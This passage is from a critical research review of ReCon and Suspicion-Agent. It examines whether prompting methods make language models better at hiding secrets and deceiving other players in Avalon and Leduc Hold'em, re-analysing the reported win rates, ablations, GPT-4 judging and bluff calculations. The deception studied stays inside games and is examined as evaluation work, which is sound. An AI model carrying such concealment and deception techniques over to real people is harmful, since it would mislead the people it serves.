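The drawback is clearer in an example where Merlin is Player 2 and the evil players are 1 and 6. With chain-of-thought prompting, Merlin remarks that Players 1 and 6 have been quiet, which singles out the two players he secretly knows are evil. With ReCon, he recommends a "revised team" of Players 1, 2, 4 and 5, which is the same team the leader has already proposed and includes the Assassin, Player 1. Wang and colleagues praise this as a way to protect Merlin's identity. It may well do so, but it also gives the Assassin a chance to sabotage the quest, and good players are instructed to aim for a team with no evil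 player.

### The same prompts for evil players

The procedure works the same way for Morgana, because three of the four prompts have a blank for the player's role and the THINK and SPEAK prompt refers only to "your role's main objective". She checks whether a speech gives away her role so that she can keep up her disguise, and she revises it to improve evil's chances of winning.

However, none of these prompts explicitly instructs Morgana to choose a false belief and get someone to hold it. That goal comes from her role instructions, which are to pretend to be Merlin and mislead Percival and the good side. The baseline also needs these instructions to play the role, so any advantage ReCon gives Morgana would come from carrying out this deception more carefully or from playing better in other ways.

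Some of the other instructions discourage patient deception. Evil players should try to include an evil player on each team, ideally only one. When an evil player goes on a quest, the default is to sabotage it, "even if it risks revealing your identity". An agent that follows the default will never support an early quest to gain trust. Even an agent that understands the other players' beliefs well would have to go against its instructions to do so.

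### GPT-3.5 drafts and GPT-4 revises

GPT-3.5 writes the first thought and speech, and GPT-4 revises them. Wang and colleagues do not say explicitly which model runs the two perspective steps, but GPT-3.5 presumably guesses the roles, since that is part of drafting, and GPT-4 presumably analyses the listeners, since that is part of revision. They used the June 2023 versions of both models at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some variety in the output. They also built a version on Claude 2, but they describe how the steps are split between models only for the GPT version.

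Switching models makes it harder to tell why a revised speech is better. In the Merlin example, the second model could have removed the accusation because it was stronger, was revising a draft, had new instructions about strategy, or had considered the listeners. The baseline also improved on GPT-4, so the better model accounts for part of ReCon's higher success rate.

The conference paper also tests ReCon on BigTom, a set of short stories with questions about what a character believes or will do. This test doesn't require the models to hide anything. In one story, Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk after a coworker has swapped the oat milk for almond milk. Wang and colleagues scored two open models, LLaMA-7b-Chat and LLaMA-13b-Chat, after each stage of ReCon.

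| Average score on BigTom | LLaMA-7b-Chat | LLaMA-13b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReCon after drafting | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| ReCon after revision | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Drafting alone was about as good as chain-of-thought, and nearly all the gain came from the revision. BigTom has no Assassin to hide information from, so the revision must have improved the answers in some other way. It may have helped the models understand the characters' beliefs, or just given them another chance to correct a mistake. Revision in Avalon could help for the same reasons.

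## Does recursive contemplation win more games for the deceiving side?

Evil players won about 71% of their games when they used ReCon and probably about 17% when they used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting against the same opponents. ReCon as a whole seems to have helped the deceiving side a great deal. It is much less clear that reasoning about other players' beliefs was responsible, because most of the gain appeared when GPT-4 revised the players' thoughts and speeches, even if the agent never considered how its listeners would react.

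### The games

Wang and colleagues had language models play complete six-player games in which everyone on a side used the same method. They tested methods for the good side against evil players using CoT, and methods for the evil side against good players using full ReCon. They gave evil the stronger opponent because evil already has an advantage in Avalon.

The evil side's advantage comes partly from the rules. Good players have to infer roles from proposals, votes and quest results, while evil players can coordinate from the start (*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026). The advantage also appears with other kinds of player. In *AvalonBench* (2023), ChatGPT won 22.2% of games as good and 66.7% as evil, while simple rule-based bots won 38.2% and 61.8%.

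The first version of the ReCon paper compared ReCon only with CoT. The conference version added plain prompting and Tree-of-Thoughts, in which a model writes several candidate plans and evaluates them before choosing one. Like ReCon, Tree-of-Thoughts makes the model deliberate for longer than CoT does, but it doesn't direct the model's attention to other players' beliefs. ReCon had the highest success rate in every setting, so extra deliberation alone did not match it.

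Wang and colleagues tested the good side with both ChatGPT and Claude 2, but the evil side only with ChatGPT. They also tried LLaMA-2, which failed to follow the response format rules, such as putting a vote in square brackets. Each condition had about 20 games. The table gives the results for ChatGPT, with game counts inferred from the percentages.

| Good side | Evil side | Good wins | Evil wins | Likely good wins | 95% interval for good |
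|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | CoT | 15.0% | 85.0% | 3 of 20 | 5% to 36% |
| ReCon | CoT | 83.3% | 16.7% (the remainder) | 15 of 18 | 61% to 94% |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% as printed, probably 29.4% | 70.6% | 5 of 17 | 13% to 53% |
| CoT | ReCon | not reported | not reported | – | – |

The printed win rates for ReCon on both sides, 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil, add up to only 90%, although every game of Avalon has a winner. Both the 2023 version and the conference version give these figures. The most likely explanation is that 19.4% is a misprint for 29.4%, because 70.6% matches 12 evil wins in 17 games, which would leave good with 5 wins, or 29.4%. Unfinished games are a less likely explanation, because no total of 40 games or fewer can produce both printed percentages.

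The intervals are wide because 20 games is a small sample. If a team wins a share p of n games, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 10 wins in 20 games this is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11,

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 22 percentage points, in each direction. For the difference between two such conditions, the margin is about 31 points. (The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works better with small samples.) The difference between CoT and ReCon is large enough to stand out in samples of this size. Many of the differences between versions of ReCon are not.

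### Which side gained more?

To address the concern that ReCon could also help people deceive, Wang and colleagues compare games in which both sides use CoT with games in which both use ReCon. Evil's win rate fell from 85.0% with CoT to 70.6% with ReCon, while good's rose from 15.0% to 19.4% (as printed). They conclude that ReCon is more effective for detecting deception than for carrying it out.

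ReCon looks less helpful to the deceiving side when it is added to one side at a time. When evil players used CoT, giving good players ReCon raised good's win rate from 15% to 83%, a gain of 68 points. Giving evil players ReCon as well then raised evil's win rate from about 17% to 71%, a gain of 54 points.

The 17% is inferred from good's 83.3% win rate in the games between ReCon and CoT, which leaves 16.7% for evil. The significance test that Wang and colleagues report for the evil side supports this figure. Its p-value is 0.0016, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if ReCon and CoT were equally good for evil. An approximate test comparing 12 wins in 17 games for ReCon with 3 in 18 for CoT gives about 0.001. If evil players using CoT had won 6 of 18, the p-value would have been about 0.03.

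Good's gain exceeds evil's by 14 points, but both gains use the same games between ReCon good players and CoT evil players. When one gain is subtracted from the other, those games cancel out:

(83.3 − 15.0) − (83.3 − 29.4) = 29.4 − 15.0 = 14.4.

The claim that good benefited more therefore depends on 5 wins in 17 games compared with 3 in 20. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −12 to +40 points, so either side could have gained more. If the printed 19.4% is correct, the difference is only about 4 points.

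The missing pairing, CoT good players against ReCon evil players, would show whether ReCon helps evil players win more often against ordinary opponents, though they already win 85% of those games without it and could gain at most 15 points. It would also show how much ReCon protects good players against evil players who also use it. If CoT good players won 5% of their games against ReCon evil players, for example, ReCon would have raised their win rate by about 24 points, but if they won 25%, it would have added almost nothing.

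In the games between ReCon and CoT, only the good side used GPT-4. When evil players switched to ReCon, they gained GPT-4 as well as the new instructions, so some of their 54-point improvement could come from having the same model as their opponents. Running CoT on GPT-4 raised good players' win rate to 40.0%, but there is no corresponding result for evil players.

Evil's win rate also counts games in which the Assassin identified Merlin, so it can rise because the Assassin got better at spotting Merlin rather than at deceiving others.

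### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues removed four parts of ReCon in turn: the whole drafting stage (formulation), the whole revision stage (refinement), the first-order role guesses within drafting, and the second-order consideration of listeners' perspectives within revision.

The win rates below are estimates based on the published p-values, except those for full ReCon and for CoT on the good side. Each p-value compares a version with CoT, which won about 3 of 20 games as good and 3 of 18 as evil. If the other version also played about 20 games, only a narrow range of win counts would produce the published p-value.

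| Version | Good win rate | p-value against CoT | Evil win rate | p-value against CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 15% | – | about 17% | – |
| ReCon without refinement | about 50% | 0.0183 | about 25% | 0.5484 |
| ReCon without the second-order step | about 45% | 0.0427 | about 60% | 0.0074 |
| ReCon without the first-order step | about 47% | 0.0321 | about 58% | 0.0114 |
| ReCon without formulation | about 70% | 0.0005 | about 60% | 0.0074 |
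| Full ReCon | 83% | 0.00003 | 71% | 0.0016 |

The cleanest test of second-order reasoning compares full ReCon with the version that lacks only the second-order step. GPT-4 revises the speech in both, so neither the model nor the revision step can explain a difference in results.

For good players, adding this step raised the win rate from about 45% to 83%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the estimated counts, which is reasonable evidence that the step helped them. It may have especially helped Merlin, who has the most to lose from a revealing speech.

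For evil players, the same step raised the win rate only from about 60% to 71%. The p-value is about 0.7, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −19 to +37 percentage points, so the step may have helped evil considerably, had no effect or hurt. Wang and colleagues would have needed about 310 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The contrast between the sides is easier to see by starting with CoT and adding the parts of ReCon in order.

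| Part added | Change for good | Change for evil |
|---|---|---|
| Private thinking and role guesses | +35 points | +8 points |
| Revision by GPT-4, without considering listeners | −5 points | +35 points |
| Considering how listeners would hear the draft | +38 points | +11 points |
| Total | +68 points | +54 points |

Good players benefited from the two stages that include perspective-taking, whereas evil players benefited mainly from the revision. Wang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their results.

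Guessing roles helps evil players only a little, probably because they already know who is on each side. They can still guess which good player is Merlin, but that matters mostly at the end of the game.

The 35-point gain from revision is harder to explain, because evil players got a second draft, new instructions and a stronger model together. Wang and colleagues could have separated these effects by having GPT-3.5 revise its own speeches, or by giving GPT-4 to evil players who used CoT. If the gain came from GPT-4, it might still involve reasoning about other minds, since GPT-4 can consider what the good players believe without being told to, but the second-order instruction would not be the cause.

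On the good side, full ReCon did better than CoT run entirely on GPT-4 (p ≈ 0.009), so a better model does not explain all of ReCon's success there. The version without refinement also beat CoT, although it presumably used only GPT-3.5.

### What the significance tests compare

Every p-value in the ablation table tests whether a version of ReCon did better than CoT. An ablation is meant to show whether full ReCon did better than the version with a part missing, and the table gives no p-value for that comparison.

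The difference matters most for evil's second-order step. Without that step, evil players still did significantly better than with CoT (p = 0.0074). Wang and colleagues present this result as support for their approach. It does support the other parts of ReCon, but it also means that evil players could do much better than the baseline without being told to consider what others thought of them. Only the version without refinement did not clearly help evil.

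Wang and colleagues ran 15 of these tests, including five for Claude 2. Running that many makes it more likely that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for this, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0033. Only three results meet it: full ReCon on the good side, full ReCon on the evil side, and ReCon without formulation on the good side. The first two are the strongest evidence that the whole procedure works with ChatGPT.

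Some of the other results are hard to explain except by chance or complicated interactions between the parts. The first-order step is part of formulation, so removing formulation should remove it too. Yet good players won about 70% of games without formulation and only about 47% without the first-order step, so removing more of the procedure seems to have done less harm. Chance could easily produce this 23-point gap in samples of this size.

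Changing the speaking style also had about as large an effect as evil's second-order step. Wang and colleagues found ReCon's speeches too formal and told the model to sound more human. ReCon's success rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8% with human-like speech, and to 70.0% when the private thoughts were human-like too. Either wording that has little to do with beliefs can change the success rate by around 10 points, or these drops are noise, in which case evil's 11-point gain from the second-order step could easily be noise too.

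### The results with Claude 2

The Claude 2 games are a partial check on the role of GPT-4, because Wang and colleagues name only one Claude model, which probably produced both the drafts and the revisions. They increased the number of Claude 2 games from about 20 per version to about 40 after most of the results fell short of statistical significance.

| Version, playing good | Wins in about 20 games | Wins in about 40 games |
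|---|---|---|
| CoT | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| ReCon without the first-order step | 55.0% | 52.6% |
| ReCon without formulation | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ReCon without the second-order step | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| ReCon without refinement | 75.0% | 63.9% |
| Full ReCon | 78.9% | 73.7% |

In the larger sample, full ReCon beat CoT by 29 points (p ≈ 0.01), so it seems to help good players even without a stronger model. The gain was smaller than with ChatGPT, partly because Claude 2 already won nearly half its games with CoT.

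The second-order step again seemed more useful than refinement without it. Good players won 63.9% of games with no refinement, 60.0% with refinement but no second-order step, and 73.7% with both. The three conditions ranked the same way for good players using ChatGPT, but the 14-point difference here between refinement with and without the second-order step has a 95% interval from −7 to +33.

Win rates can be unstable over only 20 games. The version without refinement won 75.0% of its first 20 games, almost matching full ReCon. If the larger sample includes those games, as the description suggests, it won only 8 of the remaining 16.

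Wang and colleagues reported no results for an evil side using Claude 2. Their evidence that ReCon helps the deceiving side therefore comes only from the ChatGPT version, in which GPT-4 takes over partway through.

### A rerun with a newer model

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) later tested ReCon's evil players against a wider range of opponents. They ran ReCon on GPT-4.1 in six-player games with four good players and two evil ones. They removed Merlin and the Assassin to focus on detecting deception, so evil could not win by guessing Merlin's identity.

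The paper that introduced the GRAIL agent compared ReCon with two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also tested GRAIL, which plays only on the good side and calculates the probability that each player is evil. Each pairing played 20 games, and the table shows how often evil won.

| Good team | ReCon as evil | DeepSeek-R1 as evil | o4-mini as evil |
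|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 85% | 50% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 30% | 10% |
| GRAIL | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| All four | 75% | 46% | 36% |

ReCon was the most successful evil team against each of these opponents. It won 60 of 80 games, compared with 37 for DeepSeek-R1 and 29 for o4-mini. These gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

ReCon did much worse on the good side. Against the same three evil teams, it won 30% of its games, slightly more than o4-mini's 27% but far less than DeepSeek-R1's 65%. When ReCon played itself, the good side won only 15% of games. That is no better than CoT against CoT in the original experiment, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the games had different rules and models. This rerun does not support the claim that ReCon helps good players more than evil ones.

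It also does not show that ReCon's instructions made evil stronger, because Rahimirad and colleagues did not test a GPT-4.1 evil team without those instructions. GPT-4.1 may play evil better than the two reasoning models, with or without ReCon. The researchers also did not test ReCon with any of its parts removed, so the results cannot show whether the second-order step mattered.

*Strategist* (2024) reports that an Avalon agent that improves its strategies through simulated games performed similarly to an adapted version of ReCon. The adapted version asked the model to contemplate recursively, but this comparison also did not test that instruction separately.

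Even without an Assassin, evil's win rate is an imperfect measure of deception. In the game that Rahimirad and colleagues used, evil wins if the players reject five teams in a row. Evil can therefore win because the good players cannot agree on a team, even if nobody believes its lies.

Rahimirad and colleagues also had GRAIL play against people. GRAIL's confidence about who was evil rose faster against language-model agents, including ReCon, than against humans, and the researchers concluded that the humans were better at deception. But ReCon won 55% of its games against GRAIL, while the human evil players won 33% of theirs against teams of three GRAIL agents and one person. An evil team's win rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well it hides, although these results come from different groups of players in different conditions.

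## Does recursive contemplation hide secrets better in speech?

GPT-4 compared responses written for the same moment in a game and rated ReCon's Merlin and Percival as giving away less than players using CoT. Part of this advantage probably comes from thinking privately before speaking. The two perspective steps improved concealment only when combined with the rest of ReCon. GPT-4 never rated the evil players' lies.

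### How GPT-4 compared the responses

Win rates depend on everyone at the table, so Wang and colleagues also examined what individual players wrote. They ran 20 games with ChatGPT and collected the prompts that good players received. For each prompt, they generated four responses: one with full ReCon, one without refinement, one without formulation and one with CoT. This gave them more than 2,300 responses, or about 575 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and chose the better one on each of six criteria:

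- concealment, or how much the player might accidentally expose;
- logic, or whether the player's analysis of the game makes sense;
- contribution to the team's success;
- persuasiveness, or how well the statement would influence other players' decisions;
- useful information;
- creativity.

A version's score is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred its response. Both responses in a pair follow the same game history, so a lucky quest or a weak opponent cannot explain the preference. But at most one of the four versions' responses could have been spoken in the actual game, so the scores don't measure how listeners would have reacted.

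GPT-4 preferred ReCon to CoT on all six criteria. Wang and colleagues call the advantage significant, but they report statistical tests for win rates and for a human check of GPT-4's verdicts, not for these preferences.

According to the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4 judged concealment from the final speech alone, and Wang and colleagues assessed it only for Merlin and Percival because Loyal Servants have nothing to hide. If the four good players received equal numbers of prompts, this restriction leaves about 290 prompts. A preference share near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and probably more, because speeches from the same game are not independent.

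This evaluation tests only whether good players keep their secrets. The sample contains no responses from evil players, so GPT-4 never judged whether Morgana convincingly claimed to be Merlin, and the results cannot show whether ReCon makes anyone a better liar.

### Two speeches by Percival

Wang and colleagues reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on one pair of speeches by Percival, who is Player 1. Player 2 is the Assassin, Player 3 is Morgana and Player 6 is Merlin. With CoT, Percival supports a team of Players 2 and 3, which would send both evil players on the quest, and agrees that the team should include an evil player "for balance". With ReCon, he suggests adding Player 4 and either himself or Player 5.

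GPT-4 preferred the ReCon speech on concealment, logic, contribution and creativity. On concealment, it rated the ReCon speech only "marginally safer" and judged that the CoT speech also kept the secret. A slight preference like this counts as much towards the final share as a preference in a pair where Merlin announces who he is.

The Assassin could still learn something from the CoT speech that GPT-4's printed explanation leaves out. Merlin knows that Players 2 and 3 are evil and would rarely support them as a team, so the Assassin can probably rule out Player 1, which would improve the odds of a random guess from one in four to one in three. GPT-4 may therefore have picked the right speech without working out what the Assassin could infer from it.

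GPT-4 rated the CoT speech as more persuasive, partly because the speech agreed with the consensus. It also rated the speech as more informative, even though its advice would have been disastrous for Percival's side.

### Removing the perspective steps

Formulation and refinement each improved the concealment score. The effect of the perspective steps depended on which other parts of ReCon the agent had.

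| Starting version | Step removed | Concealment | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | First-order | Worse | All worse |
| Full ReCon | Second-order | Worse | All worse |
| ReCon without refinement | First-order | No worse, apparently better | Nearly all worse |
| ReCon without formulation | Second-order | No worse, apparently better | Nearly all worse |

The phrase "apparently better" is based on an ambiguous passage. Wang and colleagues write that removing the steps from the partial versions lowered nearly every score except concealment, but then refer to "reduced" concealment scores in the same comparisons. They most likely mean that the agents gave away more with the perspective step than without it.

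They conclude that each perspective step needs the other stage to protect a secret. This makes sense for the first-order step, because Merlin's role guesses name the evil players and go into the prompt for his speech. Without refinement, the model has no later chance to remove a name that slips into the speech.

The second-order result is harder to explain this way. Even in the version without formulation, the model revises its speech right after searching for revealing clues. If imagining the listeners were enough to protect a secret, this version should have benefited. Listing the clues just before rewriting the speech may have made the model more likely to reveal its secrets, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

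### A private place to think

Wang and colleagues explain that ReCon hides information through private drafting and the chance to revise, and they don't mention perspective-taking. In one of their examples, Merlin is responding to a team that includes an evil player. He writes privately that he knows Player 3 is evil and must reject the team without revealing his identity. In public, he says that his intuition favours the team that succeeded before. The secret determines his vote, but he gives a reason that any good player could have given.

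Private drafting could explain why formulation improved concealment, and why the partial versions hid secrets just as well without their perspective steps. But it doesn't explain why removing either perspective step from full ReCon made concealment worse, since the agent could still draft privately and revise its speech. This is the best evidence in the evaluation that perspective-taking helps protect a secret.

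The second-order step includes a search for revealing clues, and this search may account for some of the step's benefit without any perspective-taking. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the sample Wang and colleagues describe covers only four versions, and the perspective comparisons require four more.

### Less rousing speeches

Thinking before speaking seems to have made the players less persuasive. Full ReCon still beat CoT on persuasiveness, but both versions of ReCon that included formulation scored lower than Wang and colleagues expected relative to CoT and ReCon without formulation. From the game logs, they concluded that players who drafted first spoke more concisely and made fewer provocative statements, such as promising to triumph over evil and adding "Let's unite!"

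Such statements may not persuade anyone in Avalon, since a traitor can make them as easily as a loyal player. Counting how often other players changed their votes after a speech would have been a better test. Persuasion matters especially for Morgana, who needs to convince Percival that she is Merlin as well as hide that she is evil. If drafting makes her speeches more cautious, it could help her hide but make her less convincing as Merlin.

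Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 both the private thoughts and the speeches for every criterion except concealment, so it also judged persuasiveness partly from thoughts that no other player would read. The information score is hard to interpret for the same reason. A player can conceal more by saying less, and ReCon's higher information score doesn't rule that out, because some of the useful information may have been in the private thoughts.

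### Can GPT-4 judge its own revisions?

GPT-4 revised ReCon's speeches and then judged them, so it may have favoured its own writing. This could have exaggerated both ReCon's lead over CoT, which used GPT-3.5, and the benefit of refinement. Any such bias is less of a problem for the comparisons that test the perspective steps, because GPT-4 revised either both speeches or neither.

Studies of other tasks differ on how strong such favouritism is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judge models on medical questions and found that every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 ranks higher than the other judges did. The effect was much smaller in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where two judges slightly favoured their own model family and a third was slightly harder on its own.

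Hiding the author's name may not be enough to prevent self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this bias disappeared when judges did not know who had made each choice, but the choices were selections from a shared list, which have no writing style. GPT-4 might still prefer Avalon speeches written in its own style, even without recognising the style as its own.

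The order and length of the responses could also have affected GPT-4's judgments. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites studies in which reordering the answers changed a judge's choice and judges tended to favour longer text. Wang and colleagues do not report swapping the order. On the five criteria that included private thoughts, GPT-4 also had more text to read from ReCon, because it received both the original and revised versions of ReCon's thoughts and speeches.

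A more basic problem is that GPT-4 knew everyone's role when it judged the printed example. The Assassin has to find Merlin without that knowledge, so a hint that is obvious to GPT-4 may be useless to him. A test closer to the real game would give another model only the Assassin's information, ask it to identify Merlin after each version of the speech, and compare its accuracy with the 25% expected from random guessing.

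### The human check

A judge may prefer its own model's text because it is biased or because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. Wang and colleagues ran a similar but weaker check by asking 12 people who knew Avalon to review GPT-4's verdicts. Each person reviewed 18 dialogues, 216 in total, so apparently only one person assessed each dialogue.

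| Response to GPT-4's verdicts | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 56 | 25.93% |
| Majority agreement | 102 | 47.22% |
| Majority disagreement | 48 | 22.22% |
| Full disagreement | 10 | 4.63% |

The first two rows add up to the 73.15% agreement that Wang and colleagues report. Because each dialogue had one reviewer, "majority agreement" presumably means the reviewer accepted most of GPT-4's six verdicts, not that most reviewers agreed.

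GPT-4's verdicts were clearly not arbitrary. If it had chosen at random, it would have matched all six of a reviewer's own choices in one of every 64 dialogues, or about three in 216. However, reviewers saw GPT-4's choices before giving their opinions, which may have encouraged them to agree. They also saw only the speeches, whereas GPT-4 had read the private thoughts for five of the criteria.

The check is least informative about concealment because reviewers gave one overall rating for all six verdicts. A reviewer who rejected every concealment verdict but accepted the other five would still count as agreeing with GPT-4.

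### Human-like speech and false beliefs

When Wang and colleagues asked for a more human style, the drop in ReCon's success rate amounted to very few games. ReCon probably won 14 of 18 games with human-like speech and 14 of 20 with both human-like speech and thoughts, compared with 15 of 18 originally. These are win rates for players on the good side facing other language models. They don't show whether the human-like speeches gave away more secrets, or whether a person would have found them easier to believe.

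ReCon also beat Tree-of-Thoughts on BigTom, the set of stories about characters' beliefs. Tree-of-Thoughts averaged 0.66 with LLaMA-7b-Chat and 0.72 with LLaMA-13b-Chat. ReCon's lead over CoT depended on the type of question. The ranges below cover both stories that state the character's initial belief and stories that omit it.

| What the model has to infer | Gain over CoT, 7b | Gain over CoT, 13b |
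|---|---|---|
| A belief, from what the character saw | 8 to 13 points | 12 to 16 points |
| An action, from what the character saw | 10 points | 10 to 11 points |
| A belief, from what the character did | 1 to 2 points | 3 to 6 points |

The last type is the closest to Avalon, where players have to work out what others believe from their votes and proposals, and ReCon helped least there. ReCon and CoT both scored higher when the story stated the initial belief, but ReCon's average lead over CoT was about 2 points smaller in those stories. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that ReCon was especially effective in them, which they take as a sign that it counters misinformation.

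None of these questions requires the model to create a false belief or decide whether someone is lying. The scores also come only from LLaMA models, and Wang and colleagues have no Avalon results for those models. The scores therefore cannot show whether a model that improved on BigTom also became better at hiding its role.

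## How does Suspicion-Agent reason about a poker opponent?

Suspicion-Agent puts numbers on its beliefs about an opponent and uses them to estimate how many chips each move will earn, so its reasoning is easier to check than ReCon's. Guo and colleagues print one of its bluffs in full, and in that hand the agent's estimate of the opponent's card contradicts its own description of how he plays. With that estimate corrected, the bluff no longer looks profitable by the agent's own calculation. It was probably still the best move, because the agent had made other mistakes that happened to offset the first.

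### From game code to a move

The agent consists of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a series of prompts, with no training in the game. For each new game, a person writes out the rules, the payoffs and an explanation of how the game software records the state of play. The rest of the prompts stay the same. In Leduc Hold'em, the agent works as follows:

1. Before each game, the model reads the record of all its previous games against this opponent. It describes his habits, explains why it won or lost, and suggests improvements.
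2. On its turn, it converts the state of the game from the software's codes into ordinary sentences.
3. It estimates the probability of each card the opponent might hold, using his habits and his actions so far in this game.
4. It lists possible plans, such as raising or folding, and estimates the chance of winning, losing or drawing and the number of chips at stake.
5. It calculates the expected gain from each plan and chooses the highest.
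6. After the game, the software adds the result to the record, along with the opponent's card.

The last step gives the agent more information than an ordinary poker player would have, because a player who folds doesn't usually have to show their cards. The agent can therefore learn how this opponent plays each card. But no step in the published algorithm counts the opponent's past moves; the model just reads the record and writes down percentages.

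GPT-4 carries out steps 4 and 5 in a single response. Guo and colleagues combined them to save money, but a game still cost nearly a dollar and took several minutes. They believe the long responses made the agent play somewhat worse.

### Three planning modes

The agent can plan in three ways, which Guo and colleagues compare in their ablation.

| Mode | What the model writes about the opponent |
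|---|---|
| Zero-order, or "vanilla" | Nothing specific; the method treats all his actions as equally likely |
| First-order | His habits and the probable identity of his card |
| Second-order | The same, plus when he reacts to the agent's moves and what he believes about the agent's habits |

The zero-order agent still reviews its past games, so it can pick up some information about the opponent indirectly. For example, it might notice that its raises keep failing and decide to raise less.

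The second-order mode adds two questions to the review in step 1. The first is when the agent's actions are likely to influence the opponent, and when he will decide based only on his own hand. For the second, the model takes the opponent's position, seeing the agent's actions but not its card, and infers what he believes about how the agent plays each card. Guo and colleagues were surprised that adding these questions was enough. De Weerd and colleagues' simulated agents reach a higher order by running the lower-order procedure again from the opponent's side.

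The paper prints only parts of the prompts, but longer versions appear in the code of a Suspicion-Agent demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications. In those versions, the modes also differ in how the model estimates its chance of winning. In first-order mode, it applies one overall estimate to every plan, while in second-order mode it makes a separate estimate for each plan, based on what the opponent would do "if he sees my action".

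In symbols, the first-order value of a plan a is

V(a) = W × gain(a) − L × loss(a),

where W and L are the chances of winning and losing. The second-order value is

V(a) = W(a) × gain(a) − L(a) × loss(a),

where W(a) and L(a) depend on the plan. To find W(a), the model takes each card the opponent might hold, multiplies its probability by the chance that he responds to plan a in a way that lets the agent win, and adds up the results.

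This makes a large difference to bluffing. A bluff works by making the opponent fold, but in the first-order formula a raise changes the number of chips at stake without changing the chance of winning. If the agent expects to lose more often than it wins, a bigger bet increases its expected loss. A first-order agent that follows the formula therefore has no reason to bluff, however well it understands its opponent.

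The agent could learn how often the opponent folds to a raise from his past reactions alone, as in the black-box manipulation Alon and colleagues describe. Neither formula includes what the opponent believes about the agent. That belief can still affect the plan because the model reads it before writing the numbers, but the prompts don't specify how.

### A Jack the agent folds

In the paper's first-order example, the agent holds a Jack and the public card is a Queen. The opponent, whom the prompts call GoodGuy, has raised in both rounds. The agent describes GoodGuy as raising in the first round 70% of the time with a King, 40% with a Queen and never with a Jack.

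The agent concludes that he has a King with probability 80% and a Queen with probability 20%. This is about right. The unseen cards are two Kings, one Queen and one Jack, so the first raise alone makes a King 78% likely:

(2 × 0.7) / (2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.78.

The second raise would change this only slightly if GoodGuy raises about as often with a pair of Queens as with a King. But the agent seems to have reached its answer by confusing the chance of a raise given a King with the chance of a King given a raise, which happened to be close here. It notes that GoodGuy raises 80% of the time with a King in this position, then gives 80% as the probability that he has a King.

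Next, the agent estimates its chance of losing. A Jack loses to both a King and a pair of Queens, so the answer should be 100%, but the agent gets 94% and calls the remaining 6% a draw. Only another Jack could produce a draw, and the agent has just ruled that out. It then calculates the expected result of each plan:

| Plan | Calculation | Printed result | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 94% of 10 chips | −9.4 | −9.4 |
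| Raise | 94% of 12 chips | −15.6 | −11.28 |
| Fold | 100% of 8 chips | −8 | −8 |

The agent also miscalculates the stakes by assuming that it would lose half the pot, which is true only if both players have put in the same amount. It writes that raising would add 8 chips and bring the pot to 24, so the pot must now contain 16. GoodGuy has bet 10 of those and the agent 6. The agent would therefore lose 6 chips if it folded, and at least 14 if it raised and lost the hand.

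None of these mistakes changes the decision. Folding is clearly best when the agent is almost certain to lose, whether a raise would lose 11 chips or 16. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 struggles to consistently produce accurate equations and results when it must average over the opponent's possible cards. They suggest giving parts of the task to specialised models or tools.

### A Jack the agent bluffs with

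The second-order example is a closer decision. The agent again has a Jack, but it is the first round and there is no public card yet. GoodGuy has called, and the agent can raise, check or fold. It writes that raising could make GoodGuy believe it has a higher card.

The agent estimates a 70% chance that GoodGuy has a Jack, 20% for a Queen and 10% for a King. A call does suggest a weaker card, since by the agent's account he calls 70% of the time with a Jack, 40% with a Queen and 20% with a King. But the agent holds one of the two Jacks, so only one Jack remains, compared with two Queens and two Kings. Bayes' rule gives

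P(Jack | call) = (1/5 × 0.7) / (1/5 × 0.7 + 2/5 × 0.4 + 2/5 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37.

The same calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the other two cards.

| GoodGuy's card | Copies left | Chance he calls | Agent's estimate | Bayes' rule | Chance he folds to a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 80% |
| Queen | 2 | 40% | 20% | 42% | 40% |
| King | 2 | 20% | 10% | 21% | 0% |

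The agent was right that the call made a Jack more likely, because the probability rises from 20% to 37%. But its estimate was nearly double the correct figure, and the most likely card is a Queen. Forgetting to count the remaining cards explains only part of the error, because the probability of a Jack would have been only 54% even if all three cards had been equally common. As in the first example, the agent seems to have used the chance that an opponent with a Jack would call as the chance that an opponent who called has a Jack.

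The prompt may encourage this. The template in the Hugging Face code has the model write the opponent's action with a probability, then the card he "tends to have" with its own probability. It requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, but doesn't require the model to count the remaining cards or use Bayes' rule.

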